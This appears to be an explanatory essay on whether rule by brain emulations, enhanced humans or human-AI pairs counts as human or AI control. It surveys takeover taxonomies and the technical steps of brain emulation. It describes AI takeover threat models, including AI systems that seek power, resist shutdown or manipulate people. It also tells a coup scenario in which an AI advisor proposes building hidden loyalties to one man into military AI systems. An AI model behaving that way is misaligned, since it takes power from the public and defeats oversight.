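# Uploads, enhanced humans and human-AI mergers: do they count as human control or AI control?

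## How AI catastrophes are sorted by who holds control

Much of the research on how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do lasting damage to civilisation as a whole sorts the possible catastrophes by who would end up in control of the long-run future. Control here means lasting power over how civilisation develops. The usual answers are "AI systems" and "a small group of people". A few possible futures fit neither answer well, because the ruler might be a copy of a human brain running on a computer, a person whose mind works far beyond the present human range, or a person so entangled with an AI system that nobody can tell which of them decides.

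Who holds control matters for prevention, because a technique that stops an AI system from pursuing its own goals does not stop a general from giving an obedient system terrible orders. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, sort risks partly by whose agency causes the disaster, because this shows whether to aim prevention at scientists, states, society as a whole or the AI itself. Who holds control also affects what the future would contain. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, warns that if a few people choose the goals of advanced AI, they could end up making all the important decisions about the future.

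### Takeover and disempowerment

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems end up with most of the power. Definitions differ on whether emulated humans count as AI systems, and therefore on whether a takeover by emulated humans would be an AI takeover. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) restates a leading argument for expecting an AI takeover, which comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In this argument, it becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that act on goals, and people have strong incentives to build them. Systems with the right goals are much harder to build than systems with the wrong goals that still look attractive to deploy. Some of these misaligned systems seek power over humans, and the problem grows until humanity has lost all its power, which is an existential catastrophe.

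Thorstad thinks the argument fails at its middle step. Power helps with many goals, but an agent usually has several and might not sacrifice the others to get it. Most people find money useful but would not rob a bank, even if they could get away with it. The last step matters more for sorting catastrophes, though. Thorstad mentions that a critic could reject it because humanity's posthuman replacements might be wiser and more numerous. Whether a loss of human power is a catastrophe may therefore depend on who receives the power, and emulated or enhanced people are obvious candidates.

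A human takeover happens when one person or a small group gains lasting power over everyone else, typically with the help of AI. *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of a report on this danger, compares this with an AI takeover. Both begin when humanity develops superhuman AI, but a misaligned AI seizes power for itself, while an AI controlled by a small group seizes power for that group. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. AI systems that replaced all these people and obeyed one person would remove that check.

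The summary illustrates this with a short story set in 2030, in which Nathan Reeves runs the US government's central AI project. Reeves replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and has them build a hidden loyalty to him into every later system, including the army's drones and tanks. When the President tries to escalate a conflict abroad, Reeves surrounds the White House with robots and declares himself head of state. Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argued in an interview with Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, that gradual changes could also leave a small elite with de facto control over the world's political and economic decisions. Many defences, such as audits for hidden loyalties and better security, work against both AI takeover and human takeover, although people disagree about which would be worse.

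Disempowerment is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. It is broader than takeover because it can happen without anyone seizing control. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) point out that enough disruption can cause humans to lose control without any AI system gaining it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) contrasts newer scenarios, in which small disruptions add up over time, with the older picture of AI systems rapidly seizing control.

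The word "disempowerment" still covers several different losses, and Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates three of them:

- *Domination* is illegitimate power over people. Example: AI systems that run the police force people to work for ends they do not share.
- *Incapacitation* is the loss of people's capacity to build flourishing lives. Example: AI systems buy up so much land and energy that people cannot feed or house themselves.
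- *Disenfranchisement* is the loss by humanity, "as a species", of whatever influence it would otherwise have over the decisions that shape civilisation. Example: humans keep the Earth, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there in which humans have no say.

One of these losses can happen without the others. In Bales's Milky Way example, the humans on Earth may live very well but have still lost their say in nearly everything that will ever happen. Someone can also have power over people without dominating them. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides the team's training and positions with the players' consent and for their benefit. Bales is cautious about how likely the worst versions are. Radical disempowerment is most plausible if AI systems have goals that span huge distances and long times, and Bales considers the existing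 arguments for such strong assumptions speculative.

The phrase "as a species" means that disenfranchisement requires the loss of all human influence. Bales writes that it would rule out everything from democratic consultation down to "the dictatorial whims of a single human". Humanity is therefore not disenfranchised in this sense while a human dictator rules, even though billions of people have no say. If a computer emulation of the dictator took over, with the same memories and plans, then on a literal reading no member of the species would hold power and humanity would have lost its influence, even though the laws and prisons had not changed. Whether the literal reading is right depends on what "human" means, and there are rival definitions.

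### Three rulers who fit neither answer

An emulation, or upload, is a program that reproduces the workings of a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Suppose a popular trade minister dies and an emulation of her keeps the job. It works far faster than its colleagues and copies itself to fill vacancies in other departments. Twenty years later, its copies write the laws of every large state. They remember the campaign in which voters chose her, but they are all software.

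An enhanced human is a living person whose mental abilities have risen well beyond the present human range through genetic, medical or other means. For example, a few hundred people who grew from edited embryos might understand the world economy so much better than anyone else that parliaments pass their bills unread. They would have ordinary bodies and birth certificates, but an unmodified human (a biological person with neither radical enhancement nor close coupling to an AI system) would be unable to check their reasoning.

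In human-AI coupling, a person and an AI system jointly make decisions that neither would make alone. The story of Reeves contains a mild case, because the idea of building secret loyalties into future systems comes from his AI advisor. Suppose the arrangement continues after the coup. Every morning the advisor drafts the day's orders and Reeves edits them. The advisor learns from the edits, and Reeves's judgement adapts to the drafts. After ten years he changes almost nothing, and it is hard to say which of them is in control.

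Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable, and whose outcome is not a foregone conclusion, and to reliably achieve them. They call whatever sets the goals an "entity" and whatever the entity uses to reach them a "system", and the two can overlap to any degree. An entity can be a biological, cyber-physical or social actor, or a combination of these. Under this definition, Reeves and his advisor could together be the entity that holds control. That seems like a sensible description, but the definition doesn't settle whether their rule is *human* control.

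### The upload's place in Bostrom's taxonomy

An early and influential classification had a separate place for one of these rulers. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Bostrom then divides such outcomes into four groups:

- *Bangs*: intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster. In one example, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem and it turns the solar system into a calculator, killing the person who asked.
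- *Crunches*: human life goes on but can never develop into "posthumanity", Bostrom's word for a society of technologically highly enhanced beings. A world government that permanently halts technology would do this.
- *Shrieks*: some form of posthumanity arrives, but it covers only a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable.
- *Whimpers*: a posthuman civilisation arises, then slowly and irrevocably changes until the things people value have vanished or nearly vanished.

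Bostrom measures how much of a good future comes about, and who rules is secondary. On his scheme, a world where unmodified humans stay in charge forever and never become anything more is a failure, which he calls a crunch. A machine, however, can count as posthumanity. In a note, Bostrom says that a badly programmed superintelligence holding humanity back indefinitely would be a shriek, unless the machine was too limited to be a form of posthumanity itself.

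Bostrom's 2002 list of shrieks has three named entries and a catch-all for unforeseen cases. One is "flawed superintelligence", in which a badly programmed system takes over and carries out its faulty goals. Another is a repressive world regime, which could come from a small group that controls the first superintelligence and chooses its goals. These would now be called an AI takeover and a human takeover. "Take-over by a transcending upload" is a separate entry. It is listed first, and Bostrom says the order of his lists roughly tracks probability.

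In this scenario, uploads arrive before human-level AI. Someone transfers a mind from a biological brain to a computer, which emulates the computations of the original neural network. Bostrom stipulates that a successful transfer would preserve "the original mind's memories, skills, values, and consciousness". An upload is much easier to improve than a brain, because engineers can run it faster, give it more hardware or streamline its architecture. Eventually the upload is clever enough to improve itself, and each version designs a better successor. If this process is sudden, one upload reaches superhuman intelligence while everyone else stays at roughly a human level. It can then invent powerful technologies quickly and, if it wants, prevent anyone else from uploading. The world may then reflect the preferences of a single egoistical upload.

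The stipulation about values covers only the start of this story. At first, the upload wants what the original person wanted, so it seems natural to say that a particular human is on the way to ruling the world. By the end, the ruler is the last in a chain of redesigned successors, and Bostrom never stipulates that each redesign preserves the values or the consciousness. Someone could reasonably call the story a human takeover at the beginning and something closer to an AI takeover at the end. Bostrom does not have to choose, because he gives the upload its own entry and classifies the outcome as a shriek either way.

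Elsewhere, the paper groups uploads with AI in one place and separates them in another. An appendix on evolution groups them with machine intelligences because both could reproduce almost instantly. The policy section acknowledges that it might be important to reach superintelligence through uploading rather than AI, which only makes sense if the two differ in an important way.

### What happened to the entry later

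Turchin and Denkenberger cite Bostrom's paper and borrow the word "shriek", but their classification has no entry for a ruling upload. It is a large table whose rows give the AI's power, from today's narrow systems up to one that spans a galaxy. The columns give what is at fault, such as human error, human terror, an AI with the wrong goals or an AI "aligned with malevolent humans". Reeves would fit in the last of these columns. The closest entry describes non-sentient simulations replacing humans, and the uploaded people are its victims.

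In the text around their table, Turchin and Denkenberger describe mind uploading as one possible way to create human-level AI. This counts emulations as AI, but they give no argument for it. They then list what could go wrong with uploads. Uploads might be philosophical zombies, which behave like people but have no experiences (a risk they consider low), or they might have slightly different experiences, values or behaviour. Bostrom counts an upload as successful only if it has the properties that Turchin and Denkenberger say it might lack. They mention human-robot hybrids in a single sentence, as something else that could replace humans.

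Part of the explanation may be that Turchin and Denkenberger cover only catastrophes that end in extinction or the end of civilisation, and a stable upload dictatorship might be neither. Bostrom's supposition that uploads come before human-level AI also looks much less likely than it did in 2002. Still, Turchin and Denkenberger complain that many AI risks are "orphaned", meaning that the literature once mentioned them but current discussion leaves them out, and the transcending upload looks like a good example.

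A more recent classification runs into the problem directly. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three endpoints: the extinction of *Homo sapiens*, the irreversible collapse of civilisation and the permanent disempowerment of humans. They write the existential event as a union,

E = E_bio ∪ E_civ ∪ E_agency,

so that avoiding catastrophe means avoiding all three. Suppose everyone on Earth willingly uploads, nobody stays behind in a biological body, and the uploads run a thriving civilisation for a million years. No living member of *Homo sapiens* remains, so E_bio has occurred, and therefore E has occurred too. The formula gives the same verdict as it would for a plague that killed everyone.

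Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge this difficulty. They treat biological extinction as existential because they assume it would also end humanity's prospects. They say that an assessment which let successors carry those prospects forward would have to "define continuity and revise the classification accordingly", but they do not define continuity themselves. A single upload that rules over living humans is also hard to classify, because the answer depends on whether the upload's influence counts as humanity's. Their measure of human agency does not specify how influence is spread among people, so even an ordinary human dictator is an unclear case.

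*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) uses four classes of scenario: loss of control, power concentration, AI combined with biology, and AI combined with cyberattacks. A ruling emulation could go under loss of control or power concentration, depending on whether it is an AI system or a person. The scheme also varies its power-concentration scenarios by whether an important action is "human-gated" or runs autonomously. It is not obvious which applies when an emulated general approves a drone strike, or when Reeves approves one because his advisor has spent ten years learning what he will approve.

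A classification with only "human" and "AI" as categories needs a way to place uploads, enhanced humans and human-AI mergers. That means deciding what a ruler would have to share with people alive today (a body, ancestry, certain abilities, memories, values) for its rule to count as human control, and how much of that could change before it no longer counted.

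## Which beings count as human in definitions of human control

Every ruler so far has belonged to *Homo sapiens*, had human ancestors and human abilities, and lived in a human body, so no one in politics has needed to define "human ruler". The emulated trade minister has human ancestors and abilities, but she has no human body and, on any ordinary biological test, is not a member of *Homo sapiens*. Whether her rule is human control depends on which of these properties "human" requires.

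There are four main candidates:

- *Species criterion*: a being is human if and only if it is a member of *Homo sapiens*.
- *Descent criterion*: a being is human if and only if it descends from human minds or bodies, whatever it is made of. Births link a great-grandchild to its ancestors, and the copying of a brain links an emulation to its original.
- *Capacity criterion*: a being is human if and only if it has certain abilities, such as reasoning and moral agency, whatever its origin.
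- *Combined criterion*: a being is human if and only if it has both a human body and those abilities.

The combined criterion requires a being to meet both the species and capacity criteria, so anyone who meets it also meets the species criterion. Every living member of the species has human ancestors and so also meets the descent criterion. Moving from the combined criterion to species, or from species to descent, can therefore only add to the rulers who count as human. Some outcomes that counted as AI takeovers become human takeovers, but never the reverse. The capacity criterion doesn't fit this order, because it includes machines with no human ancestors and may exclude living people who have lost the required abilities.

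Most of these criteria come from work on extinction, where they are used to decide when humanity has ended. Applying them to control requires assuming that a ruler's power is human power whenever the ruler belongs to humanity.

### Species and ancestry

The species criterion is the simplest. In *‘Humanity’*, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns starts from the Cambridge English Dictionary, which defines humanity as all living human beings taken together. On this definition, humanity would go extinct when the last person died, and it would be just as easy to check whether a ruler counted as human. The drawback is that the criterion classifies an emulation with sixty years of a person's memories the same way as a program that trades shares.

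The descent criterion appears most clearly in an online exchange between Joe Carlsmith, whose argument about AI takeover Thorstad criticises, and a reader named Matthew. Matthew found words like "takeover" and "disempowered" vague and offered a test case in which a society gives AIs legal rights, including the right to hold office and write laws. The AIs are sentient and extremely competent, and most have alien goals. The AIs gradually and lawfully acquire the vast majority of the wealth, political power and social status, while humans thrive. Many humans also upload themselves, expand their minds and often stop calling themselves human. Matthew asked whether this was an AI takeover, and whether it was a bad one.

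Carlsmith replied with what he called a first pass at a definition. An AI takeover is any scenario in which AIs that "aren't directly descended from human minds" end up with most of the power or resources, which excludes brain emulations. It can still be a takeover if humans keep a little power and the outcome is pretty great by ordinary standards. A takeover is *bad* if the AIs strongly violate cooperative norms on the way, such as by breaking laws or using violence, or if the resulting future has very little value. To classify Matthew's society, Carlsmith said he would need to know how much power the uploads held. If the other AIs held most of it, he would call this a takeover and say humans had been disempowered. Whether it was bad would depend partly on what the alien goals would produce.

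Suppose uploads hold 50% of the power, other AIs 45% and unmodified humans 5%. On Carlsmith's definition, no AI takeover has happened, but one would happen if ten percentage points passed from the uploads to the other AIs. Under the species criterion, humanity has lost nearly all its power in both cases, because unmodified humans hold only 5%. Carlsmith's definition also ignores what uploads call themselves, so someone who uploads and renounces the word "human" still adds to the human share.

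The philosopher William MacAskill similarly includes descendant species, post-humans and uploads in the human lineage. He defines human extinction as the point when the population of *Homo sapiens*, or of the human lineage, falls to zero, and total extinction as the end of all intelligent life that originated on Earth. Human extinction would occur without total extinction if AI wiped out humans and uploads and then built a lasting civilisation, or if we died out and gorillas later evolved higher intelligence.

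MacAskill introduced this distinction for an online debate on whether to prioritise preventing extinction or improving the futures in which we survive. The debate's official wording referred to total extinction, so a world where AI killed everyone and continued to exist would count as survival. At least one participant ignored the wording for that reason. MacAskill also separated "human-controlled" futures from "AI-controlled" ones. If he uses "human" there in the same sense as in his definition of extinction, a world ruled by uploads is human-controlled.

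*What is it to solve the alignment problem?* sets out the terms for Carlsmith's 2025 series on the alignment problem (roughly, the problem of getting the benefits of very advanced AI without losing control of it). In it, Carlsmith prefers to talk about "loss of control", where "rogue" AIs end up as the dominant actors on the planet, and does not use the phrase "descended from human minds". An AI has gone rogue when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, such as resisting shutdown or manipulating people. The important contrast is between power held by rogue AIs and power held by anyone or anything else. Carlsmith gives law-abiding AI citizens as an example of AIs that are neither rogue nor under human control. Matthew's society would therefore not be a loss of control, provided that the AIs gained their power without manipulation or force.

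Elsewhere, the essay lists ways to get the benefits of superintelligence without building superintelligent AI agents. One is "enhanced" human cognition, which covers brain-computer interfaces, biological alterations and high-fidelity brain emulations. In a footnote, Carlsmith says he counts the emulations as humans because by default they inherit human motivations and cognitive patterns, so they resemble humans on many of the issues that matter for alignment. He adds that the standards for trusting a human would also change as that human's capabilities grew, and that emulations could create risks of their own.

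This reason differs from ancestry, though a faithful emulation counts as human under both. If engineers rewrote the motivations that an emulation inherits "by default", its ancestry would stay the same, but Carlsmith's reason for calling it human would no longer apply.

### Capacities without ancestry

Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord use "humanity" to mean more than the biological species. In a 2013 paper that Finneron-Burns quotes, Bostrom defines it as "Earth-originating intelligent life" and sees no reason to think that the biological concept of a species matches what we have reason to value. If people changed themselves so much that they could no longer interbreed with today's humans, he thinks the change might be very desirable. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons and moral argument. If we "somehow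 give rise to new kinds of moral agents", Ord wants "humanity" to include them.

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, reaches a similar conclusion by revising a simple definition of existential catastrophe as the extinction of the human species. Humanity will die out eventually even if everything goes well, so only *premature* extinction should count. Replacement by another kind of being also need not be a catastrophe, as long as the replacements have what makes humans special, which Greaves takes to be intelligence and a high degree of sentience (roughly, the capacity for well-being). It would make no moral difference if these beings lived on other planets, but the survival of an unrelated alien civilisation would not make up for the loss of all life from Earth. The revised definition is the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

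None of these criteria depends on capacities alone, because Bostrom and Greaves also require an origin on Earth and Ord requires new moral agents to come from us. These requirements exclude no AI systems, since people on Earth build them all, so the required capacities matter more. An emulation that behaved exactly like the trade minister but had no experiences would pass Bostrom's test, because the only capacity it requires is intelligence, but would fail Greaves's. It would pass Ord's only if something without experiences can be a moral agent.

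The capacity criterion gives an awkward result when it is used to decide who holds control. If the AIs in Matthew's society can respond to moral reasons, they are part of humanity in Ord's sense, and humanity has lost no power to them. Taking power by force would hardly change this, since human tyrants often ignore moral reasons and we still consider them moral agents. Only AIs that lacked the relevant abilities could then take over from humanity, which is not what most people who worry about an AI takeover have in mind. This makes the definitions a poor guide to who is in charge, but it isn't much of an objection to Bostrom, Ord or Greaves, who want to know how much of value a catastrophe would destroy.

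Finneron-Burns also argues that *Homo sapiens* will almost certainly die out at some stage. If only the capacities matter, perhaps people should worry less about delaying extinction and more about making sure that machines can take over the good things first. The philosopher Derek Shiller went further in 2017, arguing that if artificial beings would live much better lives than ours, we should engineer our own extinction to free up resources for them.

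### Why Finneron-Burns thinks uploads would end humanity

Finneron-Burns rejects that conclusion and defends the combined criterion. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A good definition of humanity gives plausible answers about when humanity has ended, and reflects what people value about humans.
2. Living human bodies are not enough for humanity to continue.
3. Reason, culture and flourishing are not enough either, if no human bodies have them.
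4. So humanity consists of human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing.
5. Uploads have no human bodies.
6. So if uploads replaced all humans, humanity would have ended, even if the uploads could do everything that humans can.

Three thought experiments support premise 2. In the first, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves but cannot rebuild the population. In the second, a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason, so people survive without complex language, art or science. In the third, everyone is wretched, for example under a totalitarian world government. *Homo sapiens* survives in each case, but Finneron-Burns expects most people to feel that humanity is over. The virus case is the most convincing. In the third case, it seems more natural to say that humanity still exists but is miserable and needs help.

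The argument against uploads depends mostly on premise 3, where the case against Finneron-Burns is strong. Suppose everyone has uploaded, and the uploads make discoveries, write music and have friends. They may live longer than we do and feel no physical pain. Many people would still say that what matters is intelligence and culture in *human bodies*. Finneron-Burns accepts that anyone who says this must explain why bodies matter, apart from what people do with them. Writing bodies into the definition doesn't explain this, because someone can ask why they belong there.

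The explanation comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, whose essay "The Human Prejudice" distinguishes objective from subjective value. On this view, it makes no difference objectively whether humans or robots do the reasoning and compose the music, but it may still matter to us that humans do, because we feel kinship with our own kind. Similarly, parents care more about their own daughter than about the girl next door, and they can do so without believing that their daughter is objectively more valuable.

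Kinship is a weak reason for insisting on bodies, though. Suppose a widow talks every evening to an emulation of her husband, which remembers their wedding and asks about her knee. She may well feel closer to it than to a stranger with a human body. If kinship decides who belongs to humanity, her feelings are evidence for the descent criterion. Other people would find the emulation creepy and feel no kinship with it, so the appeal to Williams leads to different conclusions for different people.

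It is also unclear who "we" are. Once everyone has uploaded, the only people with feelings about the matter will be uploads, who would presumably feel kinship with each other. Finneron-Burns could reply that people alive now have to decide whether to allow the replacement, so their attachments are the ones that count. This is a fair reply, and it makes the argument more plausible as advice to people alive now than as a description of what uploads are.

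Even if the argument works, it doesn't settle whether one upload ruling over billions of flourishing biological people is human control or AI control. Humanity has clearly not ended in that world. The combined criterion implies that the upload isn't part of humanity, but we could accept that without putting its rule in the same category as rule by a system that never had any connection to a human brain.

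### What the definitions do to forecasts

Forecasters who predict extinction need a rule for deciding who turned out to be right, and the rule has to cover uploads one way or another. In 2022, 169 people made predictions about humanity's future in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and discussed them in teams. Bridget Williams reports the definition for the questions on when humans will go extinct and how many more will be born. Humans had to be "biological creatures" that met at least one of these conditions:

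- a chain of live births connects them to humans alive in 2022;
- they could mate with humans from 2022 and produce viable offspring;
- at least half of a hypothetical panel of 100 randomly chosen biology professors from 2022 would identify them as *Homo*.

An emulation fails this test because it isn't biological. Even if everyone uploaded happily, humans would count as extinct once the last biological person died. People who grew from edited embryos would pass, however extensive the edits, as long as mothers gave birth to them. In effect, the test applies the descent criterion only to bodies, not to minds.

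The median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) expected extinction in the year 15,000, after another 500 billion births. The median expert gave the year 6261 and 135 billion births. Williams lists the possible emergence of post-human beings among the points on which forecasters disagreed. Two people could both expect the last biological human to upload in 2300 and the uploads to flourish for a million years, yet give extinction dates about a million years apart. The date would be 2300 under the tournament's rule and about a million years later under MacAskill's definition.

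The tournament's definition drew on a question from the forecasting website Metaculus. A prediction market on extinction before 2030 used a very similar Metaculus rule, which explicitly excludes AIs and emulations. One commenter on the market considered the case where all humans upload. The market would resolve as extinction, and those who had bet on extinction would collect their winnings if the website still existed.

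Forecasts of AI catastrophe also depend on which beings count as human. Hadshar reports that the tournament also asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000. For 2100, the median superforecaster said 0.38% and the median AI expert 3%. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) used the same threshold and required AI to be "a proximate cause" of the fall. If only biological people count towards the 5,000, a world with ten billion uploads and 4,000 people who refused to upload is below the threshold. Whether AI caused the fall is debatable, because an AI system might have designed the scanners but the people would have chosen to use them.

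Small probabilities are especially sensitive to which beings count as human. The Metaculus question *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017) had a forecast of 1% from about 1,800 forecasters by October 2025. A forecaster who sees a 1% chance that everyone dies by 2100 and a separate 2% chance that everyone uploads should answer 1% if uploads count as humans and 3% if they don't.

A later set of Metaculus questions handles the problem better because it asks about biological humans and digital people separately. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) asked about the period after artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do. The forecast was 2% in October 2025. *Five years after AGI, what will be the biological human population?* (Metaculus, 2024) had an estimate of 8.89 billion, and *Five years after AGI, if there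 are digital people* (Metaculus, 2024) had a median of about 800,000. If everyone uploaded, the biological population would be zero and the digital population would be in the billions, and readers could apply their own criterion for who counts as human.

The effect on near-term forecasts is probably small. In late 2025, forecasters on another question posted by will_aldred (2024) gave a 1% chance that human mind uploading will have happened by five years after AGI. Extinction through uploading would require the technology to exist and nearly everyone to use it, so it can hardly add more than a fraction of a percentage point over that period. Over several centuries, it could easily account for most of the forecast probability of extinction.

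*What's My P(doom) in 2025?*, a prediction market about its creator's own estimate of the chance of doom, applies something close to the capacity criterion. It counts an outcome as doom only if humans don't get long, fun lives and their deaths don't lead to other beings getting such lives instead. A thriving civilisation of uploads would therefore not count as doom, and neither would one of AIs with no human ancestry.

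Forecasts of control also depend on the definition. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the risk from AI and asked them when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned participants and 2450 among the sceptics. Uploads could exist by 2450, and if they are running the world then, the sceptics' date is right only if uploads count as AI. The institute acknowledges that its definition of "AI takeover" may not match people's intuitions about which AI futures are good or bad.

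### Six cases

The table applies each criterion to six possible rulers. "Depends" means that the answer turns on something the criterion leaves open.

| Ruler | Species | Descent | Capacity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful emulation of one person | No | Yes | Yes, if conscious or if consciousness isn't required | No |
| Heavily edited emulation | No | Yes by ancestry; depends if human motivations are required | Yes, while it keeps the abilities | No |
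| Enhanced minority | Yes, unless they become a new species | Yes | Yes | Yes, if their bodies still count as human |
| People who follow AI advice on nearly everything | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless their own abilities have withered | Yes, with the same exception |
| AI trained to imitate one person | No | Depends on what counts as descent | Yes, if it has the abilities | No |
| AI trained on humanity's writing | No | Depends on what counts as descent | Yes, if it has the abilities | No |

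The enhanced minority is the easiest case to classify, because every criterion counts them as human unless the changes to their bodies are extreme. But it may be too easy, since a parliament that cannot follow its rulers' reasoning might not be much reassured that they are members of *Homo sapiens*.

People who follow AI advice also pass all four criteria, but this is less reassuring, because the criteria classify the *person* regardless of where the person's decisions come from. A president who asks an AI what to do about every treaty, budget and appointment still has a human body, human parents and, at first, a working mind. Finneron-Burns mentions a possible exception, in which people depend so heavily on technology that they lose their intelligence. In that case the president would fail the capacity and combined criteria, but by then the AI might have been making the decisions for years.

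The last two rows are the hardest, because "descended from human minds" could mean several things. Suppose developers train an AI on forty years of one governor's emails, speeches and recorded meetings until it answers as the governor would. Its behaviour comes from the governor's mind, through the records. An AI trained on humanity's writing has the same kind of origin, except that it draws on millions of people and isn't modelled on any one of them. If any causal connection of this sort counts as descent, both systems descend from human minds.

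That reading is too broad. It would count nearly all of today's leading AI systems as descendants, because developers train them on enormous amounts of human writing. The AIs in Matthew's society might well have started the same way, even though their goals are alien. Carlsmith's first-pass definition would then exclude almost every AI takeover that anyone is worried about. He presumably included the word "directly" to prevent this.

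One way to make "directly" precise is to require copying of the *mechanism*. An emulation reproduces how a brain works, while an imitation learns to produce similar outputs and may work quite differently inside. On this reading, both kinds of emulation descend from human minds and neither kind of trained AI does. Similarly, an actor who has studied the governor's speeches for years can do a very good impression without being the governor's descendant. The analogy is imperfect, since the actor has a personality of their own to return to after the show and the imitation may not.

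Another way, which follows the reasoning in Carlsmith's footnote, is to ask whether the system has inherited human motivations and patterns of thought. This makes descent a matter of degree. An excellent imitation of the governor might inherit more of them than an emulation whose engineers have removed its fear, loyalties and sense of humour. The system trained on humanity's writing is harder to classify, because that writing contains very different motivations, both good and bad, and further training usually determines which ones the system acts on. On this view, an imitation would sometimes count as human and an edited emulation as an AI, even though their ancestry suggests the opposite.

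## What a brain emulation copies and how faithful it would have to be

So far, we have assumed that the emulated trade minister is a perfect copy, with her memories, skills and motivations intact. A real emulation would take several difficult steps, and any of them could go slightly wrong. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) drew up a technical plan for the process in *Whole Brain Emulation*. They call a model a simulation if it only matches the original's results, and an emulation if it also copies the original's internal causes at some chosen level of detail. For example, a program that emulates an old games console copies how the console processes information, so it can run games its programmers never tried. A remake of one game may look just as good on screen, but it can't run any of the others.

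### The steps and what each could lose

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe how researchers now attempt this with small animals. For a person, the steps would be roughly these:

1. *Preserve the brain.* Technicians treat it with chemicals that lock its structure in place, which stops all electrical activity. *Structural brain preservation* argues that long-term memories and personality don't depend on continuous activity. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients wake up with both largely intact. Short-term memory is more fragile, so the minister might lose her last conversation.
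2. *Scan it.* Machines cut the brain into slices tens of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick and photograph each one with an electron microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres are only about 50 nanometres wide, so a torn slice can break many connections. The images also show shapes much better than chemistry.
3. *Reconstruct the wiring.* Software follows each neuron from slice to slice and finds the synapses where neurons meet, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a wiring diagram, or connectome. If the software joins two separate neurons, signals in the model will reach places they never reached in the brain.
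4. *Give each neuron and synapse its behaviour.* A neuron needs a rule for when it fires. A synapse needs a strength, a delay, a sign (whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron) and a rule for how it changes with experience. Errors here could leave the minister's memories in place but make her reckless. Without the rules for change, she couldn't learn a new colleague's name.
5. *Run the model.* The computer must also supply a body and surroundings, because a brain depends on senses and hormones. A crude body might distort her moods even if the brain model were perfect.
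6. *Check it against the original.* Researchers compare the model's activity with recordings, and its behaviour with the animal's.

The last step is especially difficult with human brains. Scanning destroys the brain, so any recordings must be made beforehand, and the best probes surgeons have used record about 100 human neurons at a time. Even if an emulation matched the recordings, its settings could be wrong, because different combinations of settings can produce the same activity. A perfect emulation would still soon diverge from the original, since small random disturbances in a brain can grow. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore require only that an emulation stay within the range of what the original might have done, given the same disturbances.

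### How much detail is enough

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail. Level 1 is an ordinary AI program that represents thoughts directly, without simulating neurons, and level 11 tracks quantum interactions within molecules. At level 4, the model contains individual neurons that fire and synapses that change. Level 5 adds the voltages, currents and ion channels (pores that let charged particles through) that make neurons fire, and level 6 adds the concentrations of the chemicals that neurons use. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop, most experts thought emulation would need something between levels 4 and 6, although two thought it might at first need level 8 or 9. One participant, John Fiala, thought level 4 was the minimum for capturing what makes one brain different from another, while others thought the minimum was level 5.

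All of this assumes "scale separation", which means that the larger processes don't depend on the exact details of the smaller ones. Computers have this property, so someone can emulate a processor by tracking ones and zeros without following every electron. Turbulent water lacks it because tiny eddies alter the large ones. If brains resembled turbulent water at every scale, an emulation would have to include every detail, which would make the project hopeless.

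The plan also defines levels of success. A *functional* emulation shows brain-like activity such as sleep and waking. A *species-generic* emulation can do and learn whatever a typical human can, but isn't a copy of anyone in particular. An *individual* emulation keeps most of one person's memories and skills, and its activity is more like that of the person's brain than of any other brain. The three highest levels are filling the person's social role, having the same kind of experiences, and being the same person. Sandberg and Bostrom mostly set these three aside as too poorly understood.

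The test for an individual emulation is weaker than it sounds, because a badly damaged copy of the minister could easily resemble her brain more than anyone else's and still make decisions she would have hated. The ladder also has no separate place for values, though it includes memories and skills, and values may be the most important thing to copy in a ruler.

### What researchers can copy so far

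Zanichelli and colleagues give these figures for the animals that researchers study most:

| Animal | Neurons | State of the wiring diagram in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete, with about ten datasets |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, corrections under way |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain, 166,000 with the nerve cord | Complete |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain |
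| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, about a millionth of the brain |

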